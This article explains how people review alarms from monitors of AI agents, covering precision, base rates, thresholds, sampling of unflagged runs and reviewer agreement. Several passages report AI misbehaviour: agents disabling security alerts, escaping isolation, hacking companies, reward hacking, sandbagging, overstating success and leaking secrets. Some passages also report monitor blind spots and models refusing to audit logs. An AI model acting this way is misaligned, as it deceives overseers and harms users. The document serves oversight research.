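# Human expert review of AI monitoring alarms: precision, user trust and the risk of alarm fatigue

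## Monitors of AI agents and the people who check their alarms

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks the next step. Companies use agents to write software, prepare insurance paperwork and track down faults in computer systems. Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for or that somebody has forbidden. Some companies therefore run a monitor alongside the agent, a second automated system that reads what the agent did and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A person then judges the alarm and decides whether anyone needs to act.

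People rely on monitors because they cannot read everything that AI agents produce. OpenAI argued in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that people cannot practically review 10,000 or more lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer, but that a second language model can read the first one's written reasoning and flag problems. This greatly reduces how much people have to read, but the monitor makes mistakes and someone has to sort them out. Nurses working with bedside monitors and analysts in security operations centres, where companies watch their networks for intruders, had this problem long before AI agents existed.

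### From one agent run to a verdict

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI mentions a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted this as covering monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts. The full record of such a run, called its trajectory, contains the user's instruction, any reasoning the agent wrote down, the command that disabled the alerts, and the result.

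Suppose a monitor gives this trajectory a score of 0.8, on a scale where 0 means nothing suspicious and 1 means a near-certain problem. Its operators have set a threshold of 0.6, and every trajectory that scores above it becomes an alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would exclude this trajectory, while lowering it to 0.3 would add many harmless ones. The choice of threshold depends a good deal on how many alarms the reviewers can check.

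The reviewer opens the trajectory, finds the Slack instruction and the command, and gives a verdict. This case takes some thought because the agent did disable a safeguard, which the monitor exists to catch, but it had also misread an instruction in a way that a hasty colleague might have. One reviewer could confirm the alarm as a breach, while another could call it a misunderstanding and still want the alerts back on within the hour. In the second case, the alarm is actionable (worth investigating or responding to) even if it doesn't meet the strict definition of the problem. The next decision is whether to restore the alerts, cut the agent's permissions, pass the case to researchers, or close it.

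Monitors differ in what they look at. A rule-based monitor checks each action against a fixed list, which might include any command that changes alert settings. A language-model monitor reads the trajectory much as a person would and returns a score or a written judgement. An activation probe is a small classifier that analyses the numbers inside the agent's model as it runs, so it can detect patterns that never appear in the text.

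### The four outcomes

Each trajectory falls into one of four cells, whatever the monitor looks at. The figures below are invented and describe 10,000 trajectories, 50 of which contain the problem.

| | Problem present | Problem absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Real alarm: 40 | False alarm: 60 | 100 |
| **No alarm** | Miss: 10 | Correct silence: 9,890 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

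Four measures follow from the table.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of real problems that raise an alarm: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm: 60 of 9,950, or about 0.6%.
- The base rate is how common the problem is among all monitored cases: 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%.

People can easily confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, with the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 0.6%, but 60% of the alarms are false, and the gap widens as the problem gets rarer. A company selling the monitor can truthfully advertise the 0.6% rate even though most of the alarms a reviewer checks are false.

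A reviewer who judges all 100 alarms correctly learns the monitor's precision but nothing about the ten misses. Finding those means reading trajectories that raised no alarm, which is slow. Someone who read 200 of the 9,900 such trajectories, picked at random, would have about a four-in-five chance of finding no misses. OpenAI acknowledges that its own monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

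### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. It covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and review arrived about 30 minutes later, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). OpenAI aimed to get the more serious cases to a human reviewer within that half hour. The company reported tens of millions of trajectories and about 1,000 alarms of moderate severity, some from deliberate testing.

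That is at most one such alarm for every 10,000 trajectories. In the table, this gives only a row total, and only for one level of severity. Calculating precision would also require the reviewers' verdicts on the thousand alarms. The deliberate tests complicate even those verdicts. If an employee stages a bad action and the monitor catches it, the alarm counts as correct when measuring the monitor's performance, but it is not evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Anyone using the thousand alarms to estimate that rate would have to remove the tests first.

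Outside testers found that about 10% of the traffic due for monitoring from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026, Diario TI reported in *OpenAI* (2026).

By late October OpenAI had expanded the system considerably. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of layers for detecting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends. NDTV Profit explained each layer in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. Activation probes screen the activity first. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. To look for misses, it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. There, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the model flags something, an investigating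 agent reconstructs the sequence of events, and it can write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, the system also checks network logs and other records from outside the conversation before it decides whether to alert a person. Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and starts with the language model.

Most of the judging happens before any human sees the case. High-priority security alarms typically reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alarms pause the work automatically. In September, during a live training run, a model found a way onto the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. NDTV Profit reported that the monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes and that a responder began reviewing the alarm three minutes later.

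OpenAI does not respond that quickly to everything its monitors cover. Its paging system calls a responder to an urgent alarm, but false alarms prevent the company from keeping it on around the clock for every kind of work. Diario TI reported that only the most advanced training runs can page someone at any hour, that other traffic can do so only in working hours, and that paging is off for internal Codex traffic. A monitor may therefore read every internal Codex trajectory without paging anyone. Anthropic also uses a layered pipeline, and Help Net Security reported that its human reviewers read roughly thirty summaries a week. These summaries leave out some of what a full trajectory would show.

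### Who does the checking

"Human review" covers several jobs that call for different knowledge. The people at OpenAI and Anthropic described above mostly judge alarms after the agent has acted. Help Net Security noted that by the time a risk score appears, a colleague may have merged the agent's code into the shared codebase. The reviewer has to work out what happened and whether anyone should respond. For an agent that may have escaped its test environment, the right expert is a security engineer or someone who knows the training system.

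Other industries need different experts to review alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. When the monitor flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement call or a discriminatory one. That takes knowledge of the domain, which skill at sorting alarms quickly cannot replace. Srikumar and Nguyen have no measurements of how much worse a generalist would do, but their argument is convincing for this sort of case. Domain knowledge matters for OpenAI's customers as well. When the company monitors selected outside uses of its most capable models, it does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own human reviewers, and NDTV Profit reported that business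 customers can have the alarms sent to their own security teams. Those teams may be able to spot an intrusion but lack the knowledge to judge a credit decision.

Reviewing alarms is different from approving actions before they run. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse the agent's next action, often because that type of action always needs permission, whether or not a monitor has found anything suspicious. The expert who answers the prompt is usually the person whose task the agent is doing. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. In one interview case, an agent recommends fixes for live computer services, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.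 Finding out whether people notice the dangerous request among the many harmless ones requires experiments.

Pan and colleagues also found that 74% of teams with deployed agents rely on human evaluation, against 52% that use a language model as judge and 42% that use rules. The survey asked how teams check that an agent's output is correct, and human evaluation meant checks by domain experts, operators or end users, so the result is only indirect evidence about alarms. Only 31 people answered the question, so the 74% represents about 23 of them. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the uncertainty would be around fifteen percentage points either way, and the researchers say that respondents probably skew towards their own professional networks. Respondents could choose several methods, so the question doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that teams depend "primarily" on human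 evaluation. It seems safe to conclude that people are heavily involved in checking deployed agents, but the exact share is uncertain.

The interviews describe something closer to alarm review. Every interviewed team that used a language model as judge combined it with human review. In two of the cases Pan and colleagues describe, the judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This is more or less a monitor with an alarm threshold, plus regular checks of cases that raised no alarm.

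Experts who label alarms for a research study read a trajectory and give a verdict, as they would at work, but nobody then restores the alerts or pauses the agent. The researcher uses the verdicts as an answer key to calculate the monitor's precision, so the experts need to apply one written definition in the same way from the first case to the last. The usual check is to have several people label the same cases independently and to calculate kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In Pan and colleagues' study, three annotators reached 0.636 on a fairly simple task, labelling the industries in which the surveyed agents worked, and deciding whether an agent overstepped its instructions is unlikely to be easier.

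An expert reviewing alarms for a study therefore needs to know the domain and apply the study's definition, which can conflict with professional habit. A security engineer who usually decides whether to act on an alarm may do the same in the study, even when the task is to decide whether the agent broke a rule. The engineer would almost certainly act on an alarm about the agent that disabled the security alerts, but whether that agent broke a rule depends on how the researcher wrote the rule.

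## Precision: the share of alarms that are real

Precision depends on both the monitor and the cases it is run on. The same monitor can have a precision of 99% on its developer's test set and 1% in daily use, because real problems are much rarer in daily use.

### Precision from three rates

Call the base rate p, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f. Among N runs, pN contain the problem, and the monitor raises an alarm on a share r of them, which makes prN real alarms. The other (1 − p)N runs are harmless, but a share f of them raise an alarm too, which adds (1 − p)fN false ones. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms makes N drop out:

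precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose agents complete 1,000,000 runs, 100 of which contain a real problem. A monitor with a recall of 90% raises 90 real alarms. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also raises about 10,000 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless runs, so precision is 90 in 10,089, or 0.9%. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to find those 90. If the false-alarm rate is 0.01%, the monitor raises about 100 false alarms and precision rises to 47%.

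Better recall would barely raise precision. A monitor that caught all 100 problems at a false-alarm rate of 1% would still have a precision of about 1%. To reach 90%, the monitor in the example could raise at most ten false alarms in the million runs.

The same formula is simpler as odds. The ratio of real to false alarms equals p/(1 − p) multiplied by r/f, where r/f is how many times likelier a bad run is to raise an alarm than a harmless one. With 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a problem by 90. That is strong evidence, and it lets the reviewer read one run in a hundred while catching 90% of the problems. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so after an alarm they are still only about 1 to 111.

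For a monitor with 90% recall, precision comes out as follows.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 47% |

### From the test set to daily use

Developers usually test monitors on sets that are rich in bad cases, because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 they would have to label a million runs to collect a hundred bad ones. They can use such a set to measure recall, which depends only on the bad cases, and the false-alarm rate, which depends only on the harmless ones. Precision also depends on the ratio of bad to harmless cases, which the developer chooses when building the set, so precision on the test set can differ from precision in deployment.

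*HACKTRACE* (2026) presents a detector of reward hacking, or gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. On its test trajectories, one version of the detector caught 98% of coding models' hacks, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Those rates would give a precision of 99% if half the runs in a test set were hacks, but only about 1% if one run in 10,000 were a hack.

Base rates from actual audits vary widely. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for workplace agents, describes an audit of 4,352 trajectories that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, or about 0.09%. A monitor with the rates in *HACKTRACE* would have raised about 47 alarms on those trajectories, and four would have been real. The auditors confirmed a case only when they could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and they left unclear cases for people to examine, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

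Misbehaviour was more common in the 8,600 real coding sessions that Zhang (2026) studied for the research organisation Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Around 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and around 2% contained severe cases of overstating success, such as an agent announcing that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. At a base rate of 2%, if a monitor had 98% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, about two in three of its alarms would be real.

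The most serious failures can be far rarer. The blogger thezvi writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests that accidentally had open internet access. In three of them, the model had broken into real companies, a count Anthropic later raised to four. A 1% false-alarm rate on those runs would produce about 1,400 false alarms, compared with three or four real incidents.

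The base rate changes when a company switches the model inside its agent, even on the same tests. The security company Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A monitor with 98% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 44% on the first model and over 99% on the second. A team that switched to the model that reward hacks less would see precision fall, even though the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate had stayed the same.

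These calculations assume that recall and the false-alarm rate carry over from the test set to the new setting, which they may not. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate and got between 18.7% and 20.0% on new test cases. When the problem is rare, doubling the false-alarm rate roughly halves precision.

*BenchShield* (2026) reports a much worse result. A language model read agents' trajectories without records of what happened on the host computer or how the run earned its score. It missed 65% of the reward hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. Since it flagged legitimate runs at a higher rate than hacks, an alarm was, if anything, a reason to be less suspicious. The paper concludes that a trajectory alone doesn't contain enough information to detect hacks reliably. That seems too general, given the 98% in *HACKTRACE*,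 but it is a fair warning about hacks that can't be detected without evidence from outside the trajectory.

An operator can also increase precision by raising the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more problems. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off between misses and false alarms in most of the language-model monitors it tested. Precision therefore needs to be reported with recall at the same threshold.

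### The study of AI auditors

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported in November 2026 that AI models caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. The underlying study is almost certainly Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), published a month earlier, since the kinds of misbehaviour, the models and the background all match.

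Hall and Thompson started from the MALT dataset, which METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built from logs of agents working on its benchmark tasks. The dataset includes 103 examples of models hacking rewards without being prompted to, along with confirmed benign runs for comparison. METR found the bad examples through human labelling, keyword searches and a closer look at suspicious scores. In 2025, METR's monitors caught 80% to 90% of the reward hacking at a 5% false-alarm rate.

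For the new study, Hall and Thompson reran the test with five models as auditors, keeping the prompt as close as possible to the original, and compared each auditor's judgements with the human labels. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano came from METR's study, while GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were newer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Every auditor caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the scoring function so that any submission passed, and had written down that it was doing so. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to judge the logs.

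The ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches depends on how common hacking is assumed to be. If the auditor has 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the ratio implies a base rate of about 3.3%, or roughly 2,040 hacks to 60,000 harmless runs. With the same recall, a 2% base rate and a 3% false-alarm rate would give the same ratio. Either base rate is plausible for a behaviour as common as those in the Transluce sessions. But *Occamy-1.0* reports a base rate of 0.09%, at which an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise more than 110,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

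The recall figures also have weaknesses. MALT contains only hacks that METR's people and searches had already found, so an auditor's 98% recall doesn't account for hacks subtle enough to escape both. With only about a hundred natural examples, the difference between 98% and 95% is about three cases. The sandbagging examples are mostly artificial. METR typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

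Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't good enough where it matters to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second half of that needs a condition. If a is the share of all runs that raise an alarm, then a = pr + (1 − p)f, and solving for the base rate gives

p = (a − f) / (r − f)

If an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 8.1% of runs, the estimated base rate is therefore 3.3%. Nobody has to read the alarms to get this estimate, but the false-alarm rate must be known very accurately. Suppose the true base rate is 0.01% and the auditor flags 5.01% of runs. A researcher who thought the false-alarm rate was 4.9% instead of 5% would estimate a base rate of about 0.12%, twelve times too high. The method works for behaviour that occurs in a few percent of runs, but for rarer behaviour almost all of the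 alarms are false, and someone has to judge them.

### Actions, runs and incidents

The calculations so far have given each run one chance to raise an alarm. Many monitors score every action or every call to the model, and an agent may make dozens of them in a run. If each harmless action has a chance f of raising an alarm and the chances are independent, a harmless run with n actions raises at least one alarm with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. Gao calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per opportunity becomes 23% over 5 opportunities, 40% over 10 and 64% over 20. In practice, alarms within a run are rarely independent. If the same harmless file sets the monitor off every time, the rate for the whole run could stay near 5%. At the other extreme, it could reach n times the rate for one action.

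*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a monitor that scores individual model calls. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like token for deploying software, and was told never to share it. A second agent asked for it over up to 20 rounds, and the first often refused several times before giving in. Before each of the first agent's calls produced any output, a probe read the model's activations and estimated whether the call would leak the secret. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of benign calls, the probe caught 82% of leaking calls in new test episodes with the model Qwen3-32B.

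Those test episodes contained 38 leaks among 1,825 scored calls, a base rate of 2.1%. The formula predicts a precision of about 26%, and Raghav found that 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. The probe also raised at least one flag in 59% of episodes, close to the 64% that Gao's calculation gives for about 20 scored calls per episode, the approximate number here. Raghav points out that an overseer who halted the agent at every flag would stop most benign episodes.

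Counting by episode also changes the precision. The secret leaked in 38 of the 89 episodes in which the second agent asked for it, so the base rate rises from 2.1% of calls to 43% of episodes. Suppose the probe flagged only the 31 episodes in which it caught the leaking call, plus 64% of the 51 that never leaked (about 33). Around half of the flagged episodes would then contain a leak, twice the precision of the individual flags. This higher precision is relevant to someone who reads whole episodes, but someone who has to judge each call as it comes still faces the precision of the individual flags.

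Both figures would be lower in ordinary work. In the control episodes, the second agent never asked for the secret and no secret leaked. If one episode in a hundred involved an agent pressing for a secret, and the rest were like the controls, precision per call would fall to roughly 0.3%.

One remedy is to require more evidence before raising an alarm. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model labels individual actions as benign, suspicious or malicious, and a run raises an alarm after one malicious label or three suspicious ones. On the OpenAgentSafety benchmark, this method caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. The researchers then added rules to select which actions the model examines, and tuned those rules together with the prompt. The tuned version caught 72.8% of the unsafe runs and flagged 5.9%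 of the safe ones. If 2% of runs were unsafe, precision would rise from about 12% to 20%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the additional missed runs would do. Longer harmless runs also have more chances to collect three suspicious labels, so the 5.9% may not hold for agents that work for hours.

The other remedy is a stricter threshold for each action. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% for a run of 20 independent actions, the rate per action must be about 0.26%, and a monitor that ranks cases well overall can fail at such strict settings. Gao grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case and allowed false alarms in 5% of the cases. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning an unsafe attempt scored higher than a safe one 92% of the time. At the threshold that met the 5% limit, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

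Several runs can also belong to one incident. METR (2026) investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and 700 went on to take part in the attack. A monitor that flagged all 700 runs, along with 300 unrelated harmless ones, would have a precision of 70% by run, but it would have found only one real incident and raised 300 false alarms. Recall, in contrast, can be higher by incident than by run. A monitor that flagged seven of the 700 runs would have a recall of 1% by run, but a reviewer who followed up any of the seven would probably have found the whole attack.

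The four confirmed hacks in *Occamy-1.0* are a smaller example, since all came from repeated attempts at the same task. Fixing that task might remove every known hack in the audit, so counting the four as independent evidence of how often the agent cheats would be misleading.

### Misses among the silent cases

Precision does not measure how many problems a monitor misses. In the million-run example, the reviewer finds 90 real alarms whether the runs contained 100 problems or 1,000. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so, which the company's monitors mostly missed.

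A random sample of silent runs, those that raised no alarm, can give an upper bound on the number of missed problems. If a share q of silent runs contain a missed problem, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all clean is (1 − q)^n. For a clean sample, setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on q of about 3/n. A reviewer who reads 3,000 randomly chosen silent runs and finds no problems can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of silent runs contain one, which still allows about 1,000 misses in a million silent runs.

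For the monitor in the example, which has 90 confirmed alarms, recall could then be anywhere from 8% to 100%. Lowering the limit to ten misses would take about 300,000 clean runs, or 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The same arithmetic limits how well a developer can set a threshold. Gao shows that certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. One of the paper's experiments had only 23, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

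Random samples are still good at exposing a badly failing monitor. If 1% of silent runs contained problems, a sample of 3,000 would turn up about 30. A reviewer can get more from the same hours by reading more of the runs that scored just below the threshold. If the reviewer samples 3,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring silent runs and finds no problems, the 0.1% limit applies to those 10,000 and allows at most ten misses among them. But this leaves the other 980,000 or so untested, and a problem that the monitor doesn't recognise at all will probably score low. The random 5% that OpenAI passes from its probes to a language model also covers low-scoring activity, on a scale no human reviewer could manage, but it won't catch anything that both the probe and the language model overlook.

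Another way to measure recall is to stage problems and count how many the monitor catches. A hundred staged cases take much less work than 300,000 ordinary ones, but they measure recall only for the kinds of problems someone thought to stage.

Samples of silent cases also have to be varied. If 3,000 clean runs come from repeated attempts at 50 tasks, they provide good evidence about those tasks but little about others. The human audit in *HACKTRACE* limited such repetition by taking at most two trajectories per problem from each category. An annotator who wasn't among the paper's authors labelled 305 test trajectories without seeing an automated judge's labels. The sample included 30 that fixed rules had marked as harmless and the judge had never read. The audit checked the study's reference labels, but this sample was small. Even if all 30 turned out to be harmless, up to about 10% of the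 harmless labels assigned by those rules could be wrong.

A reviewer checking a case where the monitor raised no alarm needs enough evidence to recognise a miss. *BenchShield* based its final labels on the transcript, the grader's source code, the outcome record and the task configuration. The transcript showed what the agent had attempted, but the outcome record was needed to establish whether the attempt had affected the score. A reviewer who reads only the transcript could mistake a successful hack for a clean run, and the sample would then overstate the monitor's performance.

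## What experts mean when they call an alarm correct

Precision depends on which alarms experts judge to be real, and two experts can judge the same evidence differently without either being wrong. One may be asking whether the agent did what the monitor looks for, while the other asks whether anyone needs to respond. An expert judging an alarm may be giving any of four verdicts.

- It fits the definition: the case has the problem that the monitor looks for, as its operators wrote it down.
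- It is true but benign: the event happened, and there was a legitimate reason for it.
- It is useful: the reviewer would rather know about the case than not.
- It is worth acting on: the reviewer would do something in response.

### A deleted folder

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied agents that operate a computer through its windows and menus. They reworded everyday requests, keeping each one harmless and realistic, until an agent did damage the user wouldn't have wanted. Vague requests to clean something up repeatedly led agents to delete too much.

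Suppose a user asks such an agent to clean up a project folder, and the agent removes a subfolder called "old results". The monitor looks for agents that permanently delete files the user did not name. Reviewers' verdicts on the alarm depend on what else they find out.

| What the reviewer finds | Fits the definition | Legitimate | Useful | Worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user still needs the files | Yes | No | Yes | Yes: restore a backup |
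| The user wanted the subfolder gone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The user needed the files and has already restored them | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The user needs the files, and the agent only moved them to a bin that empties at midnight | No | No | Yes | Yes: empty nothing, retrieve the files |

Three of the four alarms fit the definition, and two are worth acting on. The alarm about the bin is the most urgent, but it counts as false under the definition because the files still exist. Operators don't need to respond to the alarm about the restored files, although they can learn from it how the agent interprets a vague request.

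The operators could change the definition to cover only the deletion of files that the user wanted to keep. The alarm about the unwanted subfolder would then count as false, which most people would prefer, but the trajectory doesn't always show what the user wanted. A definition that the monitor can check from the trajectory alone will usually cover some legitimate events, and excluding them may require facts from outside it.

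### True alarms about legitimate activity

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms. Yet only six thought current intrusion detection systems were inadequate, and seven disagreed. The interviews suggested why people might complain about false alarms without thinking badly of the tools. Many of the alarms were what one incident responder called benign triggers, meaning the tool had correctly detected something the organisation had a legitimate reason to do or tolerate.

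One manager described a rule that detects vulnerable versions of Java. It works as intended, but it produces a flood of alarms because many companies knowingly run old versions. At another centre, analysts investigated a real and unusual surge of diagnostic network traffic, then learned that it was harmless and came from a new security tool somebody had installed without telling them.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% in their title consists mostly of benign triggers, but the evidence for this is thin. One lead analyst estimated the 99%, and the incident responder, who worked at a different centre, said that benign triggers make up most alarms. Nobody sorted a sample of alarms into the two categories. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. If a tool reports something that never happened, its makers need to fix the detector. If it reports a real event with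 an innocent explanation, the operator needs to supply the missing context, perhaps by adding an exception to the rule, which an intruder may be able to use to avoid detection.

Some alarms can be classed as either true but benign or false, depending on the definition. One customer sold furniture with "drop table" in its name, which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alarm meant to detect attackers sending database commands through a website. The alarm was true but benign if it only had to match the rule's literal text, but false if it had to detect an attempted attack. Language-model monitors raise the same problem because their operators write instructions that only approximate what worries them. Reviewers need to know whether to judge an alarm against those instructions or the underlying worry.

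### Useful alarms and alarms worth acting on

Experts can judge many more alarms worth investigating than meet a strict definition of an error. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that checks product recommendations at the American retailer Target. A language model scores each recommendation from 1 to 10, and a low score raises an alarm. Experts reviewed 116 alarms and called 98 (84.5%) actionable. Only 65 met the strict definition of a mismatched product, a precision of 56%. The experts therefore considered at least 33 alarms actionable even though they counted as false.

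The reviewers explained that the definitions were ambiguous, especially for bundles, the products that customers typically buy together. A borderline pairing could merit a second look without being clearly wrong. The 56% is the better figure for comparing two monitors on the same definition, and the 84.5% is closer to the share of alarms that reviewers felt deserved their time. But "deserves investigation" is a lenient standard, and the 84.5% gives little indication of how many individual alarms would lead to a correction.

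The system's main benefits seem to have come from patterns among alarms. It runs every four hours, and in one production run a later version flagged about 500 of 1,773 pairs (28.4%). Investigators noticed that alarms were concentrated among slow-selling items in a few categories and traced them to an error in the recommendation software's statistics. Another cluster, which included an adult horror paperback suggested alongside a children's board book, led them to a faulty source of filler recommendations. An alarm can be useful as part of a cluster even if nobody would bother to correct that one recommendation.

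Hospital researchers have asked about usefulness and action separately. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients to build and test a monitor of doctors' decisions. The monitor learned which tests and drugs doctors usually order for a patient in a given condition. It gave each new decision an anomaly score, equal to 1 minus the estimated probability that doctors would make that decision for such a patient. It calculated this score from the patient's condition before the decision and again from the condition a day later. The alert score was the lower of the two, so a decision had to remain unusual to score highly.

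Fifteen physicians judged 222 of the resulting alarms, with three physicians assigned to each. At least two of the three found the alarm useful in 121 cases (55%) and would have acted on it in 114 (51%). All 222 alarms flagged decisions that were among the most unusual of their kind in the data, which is what the monitor was built to detect, so even the 101 that weren't judged useful were correct in that sense.

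The reviewers accepted one alarm about levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that a patient had been taking before surgery. The order covered one week, but the patient stayed longer and nobody renewed it. The reviewers rejected an alarm that recommended heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient whom surgeons had just taken back to the operating theatre because of persistent bleeding. Leaving out heparin was unusual but right, the medical equivalent of a benign trigger, and the explanation appeared only in written progress notes that the monitor didn't read.

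Physicians' verdicts varied with the kind of decision. They found 66% of alarms about missing laboratory tests useful and would have acted on 65%. For alarms about missing drugs, the shares were 40% and 33%. Ordering an extra blood test carries less risk than starting a drug, which might explain some of the difference, although the gap between 40% and 33% is only four alarms out of 55.

The share of useful alarms rose with the alert score, from 25% for the lowest-scoring alarms to 66% for the highest, and the share worth acting on rose from 25% to 64%. The score was still a weak guide to individual cases, since a useful alarm outscored one that wasn't useful only 64% of the time. Hauskrecht and colleagues deliberately favored high-scoring alarms when sampling from their pool of 4,870 candidates, so the overall 55% probably overstates the share of useful alarms in the whole pool.

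Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on what the response can achieve. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that watch robots and can trigger an intervention when a task seems to be going wrong. The monitors passed 61 of 75 conventional checks of detection and timing, but in the two main tests with capable robot controllers, none clearly did better than never intervening. Changing the intervention but not the alarms improved some outcomes. Similarly, a reviewer may say that an alarm about a deleted folder isn't worth acting on because there is no backup to restore.

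### Agreement and kappa

The share of alarms on which experts agree is hard to interpret by itself, since two people who confirm nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. Kappa corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance.

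Suppose two reviewers judge 100 alarms. Each calls 90 of them valid, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would say "valid" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "invalid" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Each reviewer rejected ten alarms, but they rejected none in common, so all 80 agreements were on alarms that both called valid. If each had called half the alarms valid, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

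Nesen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they built a test set of 498 product pairs. Two experts who couldn't see the monitor's scores agreed on 85.3% of the pairs. Because mismatches were uncommon, chance alone would have produced 71.1% agreement, and kappa was 0.49. A variant that fixes chance agreement at 50% gave 0.71 for the same verdicts. Both figures are correct, but the choice between them can make the same two experts look moderately or strongly consistent. Readers can work out why the figures differ only if a study reports the raw agreement and how often each verdict occurred.

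In the cardiac study, pairs of physicians agreed on whether an alarm was useful 59% to 80% of the time, with kappa ranging from 0.18 to 0.60. On whether to act, kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. Asking physicians whether they would act may have produced more consistent answers than asking whether an alarm was useful, but each pair shared only about 45 alarms, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

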